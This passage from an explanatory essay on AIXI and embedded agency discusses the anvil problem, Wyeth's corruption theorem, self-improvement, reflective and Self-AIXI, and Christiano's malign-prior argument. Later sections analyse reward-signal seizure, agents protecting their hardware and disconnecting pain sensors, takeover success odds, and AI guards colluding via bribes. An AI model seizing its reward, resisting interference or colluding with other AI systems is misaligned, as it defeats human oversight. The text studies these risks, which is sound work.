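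If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, AIXI considers the second program about a million times less likely than the first. The expected loss from dropping the anvil is about 500/1,000,000, or 0.0005, so almost any expected gain would outweigh it. Waiting does not help, because the two programs make the same predictions about everything AIXI will see before the anvil falls.

This reasoning applies to programs that merely extend a pattern. Cyan, a statistician commenting on *The Problem with AIXI*, replied that after long experience AIXI's best programs would be models of how the world works. Such a program could simulate the robot's physics and print whatever signal comes down the camera cable. When the simulated anvil crushes the simulated camera, the signal stops and the program prints blanks without any extra instruction. To predict a normal view instead, a program would have to exempt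 one piece of matter from the physics, which takes extra bits.

A commenter called itaibn0 answered that every program AIXI uses already has to treat one piece of matter as special, since it must pick out whose percepts to print. The program also has to specify where AIXI's actions enter the simulated world. A program in which they enter at the arm's motor predicts that AIXI will still control the arm after the processor is crushed, while one in which they enter at the processor predicts that it won't. Both programs predict the same percepts as long as the processor works normally, so Bensinger's argument is much stronger for the processor than for cameras and motors, whose failures AIXI can observe.

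Another commenter, dankane, imagined AIXI finding a computer whose outputs always matched AIXI's own actions. AIXI might make a trivial change to the computer to see whether the robot's behavior changed too. Bensinger thought this scenario reasonable, but said that AIXI would regard the computer as a tool, like a shovel, and that people experiment more freely on tools than on themselves. Dankane replied that AIXI would still expect to lose its influence over its percepts if the computer broke, which was reason enough to be careful.

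Dankane's reply is convincing, because an agent that can earn reward only through one irreplaceable tool will protect that tool. AIXI has to learn that its actions take effect only through the computer before it tries something fatal, but it does not have to believe that it *is* the computer. Bensinger accepted that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually arrived at a conception of death.

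### The fixes in Bensinger's dialogue

Xia first proposes lowering AIXI's reward slightly whenever it lifts the anvil or walks toward a volcano. Bensinger replies that some dangers give no warning. Programmers can punish a robot that cures cancer for going anywhere near a cliff, but a robot that rescues mountain climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal.

Punishment also teaches AIXI what the programmers consider dangerous, so it will ignore a hazard that it expects them to overlook. Small punishments may also be too weak. In the example above, a penalty of 5 would not deter AIXI from a test with an expected gain of about 10. *The Problem with AIXI* suggests that the penalty might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and avoiding it might then dominate everything AIXI did. AIXI would also notice that the punishments stopped when nobody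 was watching.

Xia next suggests that engineers damage the machine slightly under supervision. They could hold a magnet to fuse 32, for example, and let AIXI see its right arm slow down. Bensinger objects that engineers can demonstrate only the hazards they foresee. If the tampering erases AIXI's memory of it, AIXI learns nothing. He also doubts that lessons about small modifications would apply to drastic ones.

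Other proposals change what AIXI believes:

- **Treating the horizon as death.** AIXI does not care about rewards after its final cycle, but the programmers set that cycle in advance, and an accident could destroy the machine much earlier.
- **Deleting hypotheses in which reward continues after signs of imminent death.** Somebody would have to list every pattern of pixels that a camera might record just before the machine's destruction.
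- **Starting AIXI in a simulated hell.** AIXI might then fear returning there if its body were destroyed. Bensinger expects the false belief either to spread into other delusions or to give way as AIXI learns that people built the simulation.

Xia then proposes a death symbol. AIXI's percepts normally consist of 0s and 1s, so the designers could add a 2 and delete every hypothesis in which anything other than a 2 follows a 2. Although this rule is easy to define, an AIXI that has seen only 0s and 1s has no reason to expect a 2 when the anvil lands. Bensinger compares expecting one to predicting "PINEAPPLE" after a series of numbers. He makes the same objection to adding programs that halt, since the instruction to halt takes extra bits and nothing in AIXI's experience supports it.

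Xia points out that someone who sees 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 may well predict 2 and then 0s forever. Bensinger agrees, but replies that a robot's experience before it jumps off a cliff does not look like a countdown. He compares AIXI to someone who has been burned by a toaster in several strange ways in one morning. That person has learned to be wary of the toaster, but not to expect the universe to end the next time they try to make toast.

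Wyeth noted in a later comment under *The Problem with AIXI* that the standard hypothesis class already includes the possibility that percepts stop, because some programs run forever without printing another one. Martin and colleagues interpret this as death, and AIXI can consider death very likely after an action it has always avoided. AIXI can therefore believe that an anvil would kill it, but it is an open question whether ordinary experience would lead it to that belief.

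### Replies from AIXI researchers

Three AIXI specialists commented anonymously on Bensinger's posts. One saw no real difference between the end of all percepts and an endless run of one fixed percept, such as a black image with the worst possible reward. AIXI can predict a run of black images like any other sequence. It might drop the anvil before it has learned to predict them, but any learner, including a human, can make a fatal mistake before it has the relevant data.

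Bensinger accepts that every learner makes mistakes from ignorance. He objects that AIXI would make some mistakes even after collecting plenty of data about its hardware, because its prior is biased against the truth. Cyan doubts that people are so different from AIXI, and writes that anvil-like mistakes would have killed or maimed Cyan's own children if their parents had not watched them closely.

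The same specialist considered damage to AIXI's chip. Suppose that after step 718 a fault makes the choice of action 1 produce the effect of action 2. AIXI's record shows action 1, but it observes the wrong arm move, so it searches for a program that explains the change. Its class contains such a program if the fault follows a computable rule. This reply works only if the record shows the action AIXI intended. If the fault also writes action 2 into the record, the record matches the observed movement and AIXI has no discrepancy to explain.

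Hutter has always maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil. He told Wyeth that humans historically believed in souls, and that this dualism had not caused them much trouble. In a comment under *The Problem with AIXI*, Wyeth reports a further reason, which is that an agent would model its own body by watching itself through its camera as it acts, much as people see their own hands holding a pen. Wyeth adds that this model might omit the part of the hardware that produces and stores the actions. That omission is serious because an anvil dropped on the robot's head would crush that part.

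Critics of the comparison with souls replied that pain kept people from damaging their bodies even if they believed in souls. Wyeth answered that engineers could give AIXI an equivalent of pain by connecting sensors that lower its reward when its body is at risk. AIXI would not need to know what its body was, because it could learn to avoid the pain before working out what caused it.

A pain sensor would also work when nobody was present, which removes one of Bensinger's objections to punishment. But it would be part of the reward signal, so AIXI would have a reason to disconnect it and would then no longer be warned of damage.

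Pain's role in keeping people from hurting themselves also weakens Bensinger's case. He argues that agents who understand their place in the world do better than AIXI, and his evidence is that humans don't drop anvils on their heads. But people who cannot feel pain know that they have bodies, and they still sometimes blind themselves, let small wounds turn septic or jump off roofs to impress their friends.

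### An agent that recomputes its own choices

Wyeth did not at first share Hutter's confidence. They eventually discovered that they had been making slightly different assumptions about what AIXI does after its body performs an action that AIXI would not have chosen.

Suppose AIXI calculates that the robot should turn right, but an electrode in the processor makes it turn left. Wyeth calls this action corruption. The obvious way to extend AIXI's definition is to record "left" in the history and choose the best action from there. Wyeth compares the resulting agent to someone who takes over a video game after watching a friend play badly. That person learns nothing about the game's rules from the friend's poor choices. This version of AIXI likewise treats the left turn as a poor choice, so it learns nothing about the electrode, and Wyeth agrees that it may have the anvil problem.

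His alternative ignores the record of past actions and keeps only the percepts. In each cycle it does the following:

1. It computes the action that AIXI would have chosen in the first cycle.
2. It adds the percept that actually arrived, and computes what AIXI would have chosen next.
3. It continues in this way up to the present, and then chooses the action AIXI would choose after this reconstructed history.

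The method needs a fixed tie-breaking rule so that the reconstruction always gives the same result. It takes roughly t times as long in cycle t, but approximating it is uncomputable to the same degree as approximating AIXI.

The robot must also be able to see its own movements. If the camera shows a left turn where the reconstruction has a right turn, AIXI needs a program that explains the mismatch, such as one in which current from an electrode changes the robot's movements.

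This could create the opposite problem. A program that simulates the processor could predict the robot's movements without using AIXI's choices, and AIXI might conclude that it was only a passive observer. Wyeth expects such programs to predict less accurately than programs that use the choices. The robot's movements are hard to predict from physics alone, especially as no program in the class can contain an exact AIXI, whereas AIXI knows its own reconstructed choices exactly.

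For example, suppose a passive-observer program gives each movement that occurs a probability of 0.9. Over 1,000 movements, it loses weight by a factor of about 2<sup>152</sup> relative to a program in which the robot does what AIXI chooses, so it would have to be about 152 bits shorter to make up the difference. During brain surgery, the robot stops doing what AIXI chooses, and the passive-observer program predicts its movements better.

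### The theorem

Wyeth proved a precise version of the claim that this agent handles corruption well. Let μ be the environment, which responds to the actions the robot actually performs. Let f be the corruption, a rule that gives the probability of each action the robot might actually perform, given the intended action and the history so far.

We can define a second environment, μ<sub>f</sub>, that includes the corruption. It accepts an intended action, corrupts it according to f, passes the result to μ and returns the percept. In the video game comparison, the player's controller works, but a friend in another room sometimes hacks into the game and changes the moves, which to the player is just part of the game.

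The theorem states that the recomputing agent, when f corrupts its actions in μ, receives every sequence of percepts with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI in μ<sub>f</sub>. Since percepts include rewards, the two agents also have the same expected total reward, V:

$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}$$

Here π<sub>off</sub> is the recomputing agent's policy, and f∘π<sub>off</sub> is the same policy after corruption.

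The proof compares the two agents cycle by cycle. Both intend the same action after the same percepts, because the recomputing agent works out AIXI's choice from the percepts alone. The rule f then gives each performed action the same probability in both cases, and μ responds to that action in the same way, so the next percept has the same probabilities for both agents. The same reasoning applies to each later cycle through the last.

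If μ and f are both computable, μ<sub>f</sub> belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class, so the agent can learn about interference with its processor the way AIXI learns about anything else. This gives the agent a history of intended actions, which the specialist's reply about the chip had assumed.

### Learning about an anvil from harmless tampering

The robot from earlier has 1,000 steps left and a 2% suspicion that dropping an anvil on its processor would double its reward. It has two hypotheses about its arm. Under the "faulty arm" hypothesis, the arm goes the wrong way 1% of the time, regardless of the processor. Under the "processor matters" hypothesis, the arm has the same error rate in normal use, but a pulse of current through the processor makes it go left or right at random. The second hypothesis takes 10 more bits to specify, so it starts with odds of 1 to 1,024 relative to the first.

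Before they connect the robot's powerful motors, engineers apply ten harmless pulses. The arm moves the way AIXI intended on five of them and the wrong way on the other five.

The recomputing agent compares the camera image with its intended action and finds five mismatches. Under the "processor matters" hypothesis, these ten results had a probability of 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.001. Under the "faulty arm" hypothesis, they had a probability of 0.01<sup>5</sup> × 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about one in ten billion. The evidence therefore favors the "processor matters" hypothesis by a factor of about ten million, which easily overcomes the initial odds.

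Ordinary AIXI's record contains the actions that the arm performed, so it finds no mismatches. It becomes more confident that pulses are harmless, because the "processor matters" hypothesis predicted mismatches that never appeared.

| | Ordinary AIXI | Recomputing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action in its history during a pulse | The one the arm performed | The one AIXI intended |
| Mismatches in ten pulses | 0 | 5 |
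| Odds that the processor matters, before | 1 to 1,024 | 1 to 1,024 |
| Odds that the processor matters, after | About 1 to 950,000 | About 10,000 to 1 |
| Decision about the anvil | Drops it | Leaves it alone |

The recomputing agent must still infer from the pulses what a falling anvil would do. Suppose the simplest program that explains the pulses treats the processor as an ordinary physical object that controls the arm, and that a program in which the processor can't be crushed would be 10 bits longer. The agent then assigns a probability of about 0.999 to losing the arm permanently and earning nothing if it drops the anvil on the processor. Even if dropping the anvil led to the maximum reward in every other case, the expected reward would be only about 1 unit, compared with 500 for continuing to work.

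That last inference depends on what the agent already knows. If it had seen little of the world, the shorter program might be one in which electric current disturbs the arm but crushing does nothing. Wyeth therefore proposes that engineers tamper with AIXI's processor and also give it data about the external world, so that one set of physical laws can account for both the tampering's effects and the external data.

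### Damage outside the theorem

The theorem shows that the recomputing agent does as well as AIXI would in μ<sub>f</sub>, but AIXI might do badly there. An AIXI that has never experienced tampering could drop the anvil in its first week. The agent depends on engineers to arrange the harmless lessons first, and an unlucky prior could make it ignore them.

The corruption in the theorem affects only actions. The agent must still correctly remember its percepts and recompute its choices while someone tampers with the hardware that does both. An electrode that altered its memories would break the reconstruction, so the theorem does not resolve Bensinger's objection about tampering that AIXI forgets.

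A falling anvil would stop the agent's computation. The agent models this as permanent corruption, in which it keeps choosing actions forever and the robot never carries them out. This model is wrong, but it gives the anvil the same value as death if the robot receives no reward afterward. If reward kept arriving without the robot doing anything, the agent would see no harm in losing control, even though the anvil would destroy it.

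Wyeth also acknowledges that a real machine would recompute an approximation of AIXI's choices. If the approximation improved with more computing time, the machine might look back at its earlier, poorer choices and mistake them for corruption. It might then seek more computing power to prevent further corruption, though he has not been able to prove this. He suspects that the agent would have to notice interference with its own behavior to infer that it was part of the world, and that seeing other computers would not be enough.

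## Self-improvement, readable source code and attempts to place AIXI inside its world

Because of the boundary between AIXI and its environment, AIXI can't recognize that the anvil could destroy it or that it could run on a better processor. In 2014, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the later name of the Singularity Institute) argued that this limits AIXI as a model of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine repeatedly redesigns itself and becomes far more capable than its builders. Such a machine would have to acquire new hardware, change its own architecture and keep its goals stable throughout, none of which AIXI's formula covers.

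### Upgrades and successors

AIXI cannot represent an upgrade to its own thinking. According to *The Problem with AIXI*, a dualist agent could have an accurate model of its own hardware and still not recognize that an upgrade would change how it thinks.

Wyeth agrees that AIXI is not a model of self-improvement, but he doesn't consider this a defect, since an optimal agent doesn't need to improve. It becomes a problem when people use AIXI to predict what machines with limited computation will do. Wyeth (2025) points out in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that an agent with unlimited computation never needs a calculator or a scratchpad. He once hoped to extend AIXI's theory to agents with limited computation, but no longer believes the theory can address their problems directly.

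AIXI cannot model the machine that runs it as part of the environment, but it can model a second machine that way. Suppose an AIXItl robot earns 0.5 per step with 1,000 steps left, and could spend 100 steps without reward building a faster machine that would raise its reward to 0.9 per step. Building the machine yields a total reward of 810, compared with 500 for not building it, so the robot builds it. It needs no concept of itself to do this, just as it would need none to build a power plant. An agent that cannot think about upgrading itself might therefore start a chain of increasingly capable successors, if it could work out how to build the first one.

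Soares considered connecting AIXItl's output directly to its own code. He objected that the resulting agent would stop being AIXItl after its first step, so nothing Hutter proved about AIXItl would apply to it. One of his readers expected such an agent to overwrite itself with something useless, because it would start with no information about the machine it was rewriting.

Another reader suggested a wrapper that saves a copy of AIXItl, runs whatever program AIXItl writes until that program finishes, and then restores the copy. Writing a program would then be just a complicated action. The wrapper would let AIXItl rewrite its machine temporarily, as long as nothing interfered with the backup, but the restored AIXItl would be no more intelligent than before.

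### A trade that depends on source code

Soares used a simple game to show why an agent might need to change its own code even if it had no use for more intelligence. Two robots, Rob and Omega, meet on a two-square grid for five steps. Rob, whose processor runs AIXItl, carries cargo worth $1. Omega carries cargo worth $100 and will trade if Rob first commits to the exchange.

Omega reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory and checks whether they contain a simple program that will drop Rob's cargo on the next turn and do nothing else. It doesn't try to predict Rob, because simulating a huge AIXItl would be too much work. A short, fixed program written for this game wins the $100, but AIXItl never does, however many times it plays, because it controls only its output register and cannot rewrite the registers that hold its code.

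In a second game, which requires no access to the code, an agent faces a box of prizes and can either take one or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long computation, and the box contains a thermometer that destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Soares argued that AIXI could not learn to avoid the computation because it does not understand that hardware produces its thoughts.

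Wyeth thinks this example fails. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it will learn that some of them produce heat, just as it learns the effects of any other action. If it has no such control, self-knowledge would not let it cool down, though it could still learn from experience to expect the heat.

Wyeth replies that situations like the trading game almost never occur. He compares the game to one in which a doctor will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern. Most people would fail that test too, since they can direct their attention but can't control individual neurons. The comparison is less reassuring for software, because anyone who runs a program can copy it and read its code.

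He also suggested treating some thoughts as actions, so that an inner agent would choose which computations an outer agent performs. This might bring an approximation up to human performance on such tests. Wyeth later abandoned a similar design, in which an AIXI-like agent sends a few bits of advice to a limited reasoner, because an agent with AIXI's computing power does not need the reasoner.

Readable code can also help agents cooperate. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns 0. Whatever the other player does, a player earns 1 more by defecting,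 yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

If two programs each cooperate exactly when they find a proof that the other will cooperate, then both cooperate. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, which says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Here S is the statement "both programs cooperate". The system can prove that if S is provable, each program will find a proof and cooperate, which makes S true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

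AIXItl can't turn itself into such a program for one game, even if that would earn it more reward. It could build a separate machine to play in its place, if the other player accepted a substitute.

### Meeting a copy

Yudkowsky had raised a related problem in 2003, when he argued that AIXI's inability to reason about itself would hurt it in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. A person who knew that the other player was an exact copy in identical circumstances could conclude that both would choose alike, and cooperate. AIXItl cannot reach this conclusion by modelling its copy, because a program as large as AIXItl is outside its hypothesis class.

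Repeated play could give AIXI another way to reach cooperation. Two exact copies with identical histories always make the same move, and a very short program predicts this by repeating the action the agent has just taken. Suppose both copies have defected so far, and AIXI considers only this echo program and a program in which the other player always defects. With 100 rounds left, trying cooperation would gain 200 in total if the echo program is right and lose 1 if it is wrong. AIXI therefore tries cooperating if it assigns the echo program a probability above 1/201, or about 0.5%.

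The copy makes the same calculation and cooperates in the same round, so the experiment succeeds. AIXI then correctly predicts that the copy will match its move, but it wrongly treats its own move as the cause. The method depends on a long record of matching moves, which two copies that meet only once don't have. Copies with different memories may not match at all. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest for single encounters.

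Yudkowsky has warned that a rival superintelligence could exploit an agent that reasons badly about such games. Wyeth replies that an agent clever enough to foresee this could keep its code secret, or build a successor that rivals couldn't exploit.

### Existential despair

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a different failure in *AIXI and Existential Despair*. He argued that a machine approximating AIXI would probably learn enough physics to doubt that its decisions had any effect, and would then behave erratically.

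In his thought experiment, the machine runs inside an indestructible box. One wire carries percepts in, and another carries actions out. The universe around it follows simple laws from a simple starting state, and describing the signals on the two wires takes another 10,000 bits. Two programs predict every percept correctly. In Model 1, physics governs everything except the output wire, whose signal comes from the machine's actions. In Model 2, physics governs everything, including the computer in the box, and the program ignores the actions it receives as input.

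Model 2 needs no instructions for connecting the actions to the wire. Christiano estimates that this saves around 10,000 bits, which would make Model 2 about 2<sup>10,000</sup> times as probable as Model 1. Under Model 2, every action leads to the same percepts, so the model adds the same amount to every action's value and does not affect the choice.

The machine still would not act on Model 1, under which it would behave sensibly, because many other programs are also shorter than Model 1. Christiano's example, Model 3, adds a clause to Model 2 that gives a large reward if the machine ever outputs a certain 19-bit string. If the clause takes 100 bits, Model 3 is 2<sup>9,900</sup> times as probable as Model 1. The machine would output the string, get no reward, and try another string.

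A reader objected that for every program that rewards a string, an equally long one punishes it, so the two cancel out. They cancel only if the reward and the punishment are the same size. If the machine already expects 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a reward can add only 0.1, while a punishment can take away 0.9. The machine would then avoid the string, though it has no better reason to avoid it than to try it.

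In a comment under *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Wyeth replied that Hutter's definition supplies AIXI's actions to every program as input, so a program doesn't need extra bits to generate them. If a robot's arm does whatever AIXI chooses, then "the arm does what I choose" explains its movements perfectly. Wyeth considers this explanation simpler than any physical account of the computer that made the choices.

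Giving Model 1 the actions as input does not resolve the dispute, because its extra bits are needed to connect the actions to the wire, not to generate them. Wyeth's reply works only if Model 2 needs extra bits too. In Christiano's universe it doesn't, since the simple laws and starting state already determine what the computer will do. A machine in an ordinary laboratory, however, has no access to the starting state of its universe. A program like Model 2 would have to describe the computer and its stored data in detail, or it would mispredict what the computer will do.

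If those mistakes lose bits at the same rate as in the earlier passive-observer example, 152 bits per 1,000 movements, they use up a head start of 10,000 bits after about 66,000 movements. Model 1 is then more probable, and the machine has reason to act normally. Christiano notes that a machine able to observe its own hardware would lose this protection, because it could predict its outputs by watching the computations that lead to them.

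Exact AIXI has a stronger defense because no program in its hypothesis class can simulate a world in which exact AIXI is running, so Model 2 isn't available to it. The danger of despair applies to approximations and depends on how they search for hypotheses. Christiano acknowledged that an approximation might avoid this danger by failing to notice that physics explains its behavior, but he thought it unwise to rely on that.

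### Putting the agent on the tape

Several researchers have responded to these problems by redesigning AIXI. Orseau and Ring made the most drastic change in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their most extreme model, the agent is just a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, with no processor of its own and no protected channel for its percepts.

The designer must then choose the starting bits, up to some maximum length, that lead to the future with the highest expected utility. Upgrades, damage and inspection by other agents need no special treatment, because they are all events on the same tape. In Soares's trading game, a good choice of bits would be a program that writes the required commitment into its own registers.

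Wyeth and Hutter agree that Orseau and Ring's model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but because it assumes so little, they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence. It specifies what a good program would achieve but not how the program would work internally, whereas AIXI's definition specifies how the agent learns and plans.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct change they could make to AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts only percepts and treats its actions as given. Joint AIXI uses the universal prior to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program had produced both. It then works out the probability of the next percept, e<sub>t</sub>, by treating its own action, a<sub>t</sub>, as evidence:

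$$\xi(e_t \mid h\,a_t) = \frac{\xi(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi(h\,a_t)}$$

Here h is the history so far and ξ is the universal prior over complete sequences. A program that predicted the agent's action gains weight, and so do its predictions about the rest of the world.

This changes how the agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Suppose it considers two programs equally likely, one in which both machines cooperate and one in which both defect. Ordinary AIXI uses only what the programs imply about the other machine, so its own move doesn't affect the odds it gives each program. The table uses the same payoffs as before.

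| | Ordinary AIXI | Joint AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the copy cooperates if the agent cooperates | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance that the copy cooperates if the agent defects | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected reward for cooperating | 1.5 | 3 |
| Expected reward for defecting | 2.5 | 1 |
| Choice | Defect | Cooperate |

Philosophers call the two ways of reasoning causal and evidential decision theory. A causal reasoner asks what its action would bring about, while an evidential reasoner asks what it should expect after learning that it had taken the action.

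Joint AIXI has more trouble learning than ordinary AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter studied it in perhaps the simplest possible environment, where every action is a 0 or a 1 and the percept just repeats the action. They proved that an adversary can choose an infinite sequence of actions that prevents Joint AIXI from reliably learning this rule. However long the percepts have repeated the actions, Joint AIXI will still be substantially unsure at some later steps that the next percept will do so. The probability it gives to the whole run of percepts shrinks toward zero. Ordinary AIXI always keeps some fixed weight on the copying rule, so its predictions do not fail in this way.

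Their second main result, a positive one, concerns a normalized version of Joint AIXI. Like ordinary AIXI's, Joint AIXI's probabilities for what comes next can add up to less than 1, so the normalized version divides each by their sum to make them add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this version learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, in the sense that this version's probability for the correct next percept approaches 1 whatever actions the adversary chooses. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled the question.

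Both results apply to the copying environment. Normalizing fixes the original version's predictions there, which it could not do if that version gave much weight to incorrect percepts. The missing probability must therefore belong to programs that produce no further percepts. If that probability represents the chance of death, as Martin and colleagues proposed, Joint AIXI repeatedly assigns significant probability to its imminent death, even though the environment only copies its actions.

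The failure may never occur in practice, because Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce the adversary's sequence. Only an uncomputable sequence can cause the failure, so an agent that follows a computable policy would avoid it. But Joint AIXI's policy may not be computable, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

### An oracle for questions about oneself

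Joint AIXI's difficulties arise because no program in its hypothesis class produces its actions. MIRI researchers solved this problem for a version of AIXI by enlarging the class to include machines that can consult a reflective oracle. The oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions such as "Will this machine print 1 with a probability above 0.5?", even if that machine also consults the oracle.

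Such questions can lead to a paradox. A machine could query the oracle about whether the machine itself is more likely than not to print 1, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold, here one half. If it answers "yes" half the time, the machine prints 1 half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

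The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypothesis class can include worlds that contain agents like itself. It therefore gives some initial probability to the correct hypothesis, a property game theorists call a grain of truth. Bayesian learning can then work normally even when the agent's opponents are reasoning about it.

Reflective AIXI may also be easier to approximate. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that exact AIXI is not limit-computable. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, however, so a program that uses randomness could produce better and better approximations of reflective AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. In their view, its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so nobody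 knows how it would respond to a chance to improve itself.

### Agents that are unsure of themselves

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues took a different approach in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, which introduced Self-AIXI, the variant that Hayashi and Takahashi later used. Self-AIXI keeps one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. In each cycle, it picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will then act as its policy hypotheses predict. It was partly inspired by AlphaZero and MuZero, game-playing programs that train a neural network to imitate the results of their own planning.

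Catt and colleagues compared Self-AIXI's long-run behavior with AIXI's, but Wyeth found gaps in their analysis. It requires Self-AIXI's hypotheses to include Self-AIXI's own policy but gives no example in which they do. Wyeth thinks reflective oracles can easily fix this. A more serious problem is a technical assumption about untried actions, which he thinks amounts to assuming the conclusion.

He illustrates the gap with an agent that wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping in, it could also choose to sink. Staying put is worth 0.3, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI jumps because, by definition, it assumes that it will then choose to swim. Self-AIXI jumps only if it gives itself more than a 30% chance of swimming. If its initial estimate is 20%, it stays on the beach and never discovers that it would have swum.

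The same self-doubt is useful when something does interfere with the agent. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.8 in a radioactive room if it behaves properly and 0 if it doesn't, and always gets 0.5 in a safe room. If the robot has misbehaved on six of its ten visits to the radioactive room, AIXI still expects 0.8, because it plans to behave properly this time. An agent that predicts its own behavior from its record expects about 0.32 and chooses the safe room.

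Wyeth's own design, self-reflective AIXI, predicts its actions and percepts as one sequence, like Joint AIXI, and plans one step ahead, like Self-AIXI. It uses a reflective oracle so that its hypotheses can include itself. Wyeth argues that with such an oracle, it matters little whether the agent starts with separate hypotheses about itself and the world or with joint ones, because the first kind of agent can learn that it is embedded and the second can learn that it isn't.

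He also tried to prove that an agent would do almost as well as one that planned its whole future if it was nearly certain of its environment and nearly certain that it would keep choosing the best next action. Wyeth later marked the proof as broken, because such an agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not normally take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. Self-reflective AIXI can represent interference with its own decisions, but nobody has shown that it plans as well as AIXI when there is no interference.

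### Similar agents and cooperation

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), including Hutter, applied self-prediction to worlds with several agents. Each agent forms hypotheses about whole universes, which include the agent itself, its environment and any other agents.

An agent using the universal prior then has a reason to expect other agents to resemble it. Suppose that describing an agent takes 1,000 bits. Describing two unrelated agents of this size takes 2,000 bits, while describing two copies might take 1,010, enough to describe one and add "the same again". Before the agent has seen any evidence, a universe with two copies is 2<sup>990</sup> times as probable as one with two unrelated agents, other things being equal. Meulemans and colleagues prove a general version, in which the agent's policy always carries some information about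 its environment.

An agent with these beliefs treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. It can therefore cooperate with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma without reading the copy's code. Meulemans and colleagues point out that such similarity could be common among AI systems, since many may be instances of the same model. It could also arise between separately built systems that reach similar solutions to the same task.

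They define a subjective embedded equilibrium to describe where such agents end up. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. They prove that agents approach such an equilibrium if their hypotheses include the true universe. The equilibrium is subjective because an agent learns what follows the actions it takes but may stay wrong about the ones it avoids. For example, it might keep defecting because it wrongly believes that its partner would defect even if it cooperated.

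### What the repairs change in the risk arguments

Reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI and Joint AIXI all still maximize reward. The basic argument that an agent would seize its reward signal requires only that the agent maximizes reward, can reliably tamper with the signal and loses nothing by doing so. This argument still applies when the agent is part of its world, and the last two conditions become easier for the agent to assess because it could learn where its reward is stored and which actions change it.

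Ordinary AIXI may fail to connect its hardware with its future rewards. An agent that makes this connection has a stronger reason to protect its processor, memory and power supply. People who cite the anvil problem to argue that AIXI-like machines would be incompetent are therefore relying on a flaw that researchers are trying to remove.

Self-doubt has the opposite effect, at least for a while. An agent that trusts itself to carry out each action with a probability of 0.95 would give a takeover that requires 20 difficult actions in a row only about a 36% chance of success. In the earlier example of an agent with 1,000 steps left, seizing the reward signal was worthwhile only if the probability of success was above 0.905, which would require trust of about 0.995 in each action. But an agent can build up such trust by completing long, harmless tasks, which its owners would want it to do.

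Cooperation between similar agents could strengthen Cohen's claim that AI guards would accept a bribe from the agent they were guarding. Its weak point was that a guard had to trust the agent's promise. A guard that resembles the agent could estimate the agent's honesty by considering what it would do itself in the same position, and agents that can read each other's code might be able to prove that they will keep their promises. Using copies of one system to guard each other therefore looks riskier under these theories than under ordinary AIXI. People gain little from the same reasoning, because their choices are weaker evidence about what such an agent will do.

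None of these agents yet provides a theory of self-improvement, but Wyeth does not consider that the most urgent gap. He wants to delay self-improving machines, and would like to prove that direct approximations of AIXI cannot improve themselves. Such a proof might help developers build useful systems while avoiding the kinds of training that produce embedded agents. He recognizes that the proof would be of limited reassurance, since sufficiently capable systems could still automate building embedded successors.

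## Hostile hypotheses in the universal prior

In a 2016 blog post, *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, Christiano argued that some programs contain civilizations that would deliberately mislead a machine like AIXI, whereas the programs in his argument about existential despair would mislead it by accident. If the programs containing these civilizations carry substantial weight, the universal prior is malign, meaning that it would steer an agent toward harm even though the agent's designers chose it only because it favors simplicity.

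### Christiano's argument

The argument starts from the fact that a short program can describe a whole universe. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), a detailed exposition of Christiano's reasoning, uses the example of the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid turn on and off according to a few rules and can form very complicated patterns. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could specify the rules, a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life, and an instruction for what to print. The universal prior ignores running time, so the program loses no weight if life takes billions of years to appear.

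The inhabitants of such a universe could affect what the program prints. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could control its output by moving iron. A civilization that understood its own physics could identify the parts of its universe that short programs are most likely to read, and control those parts.

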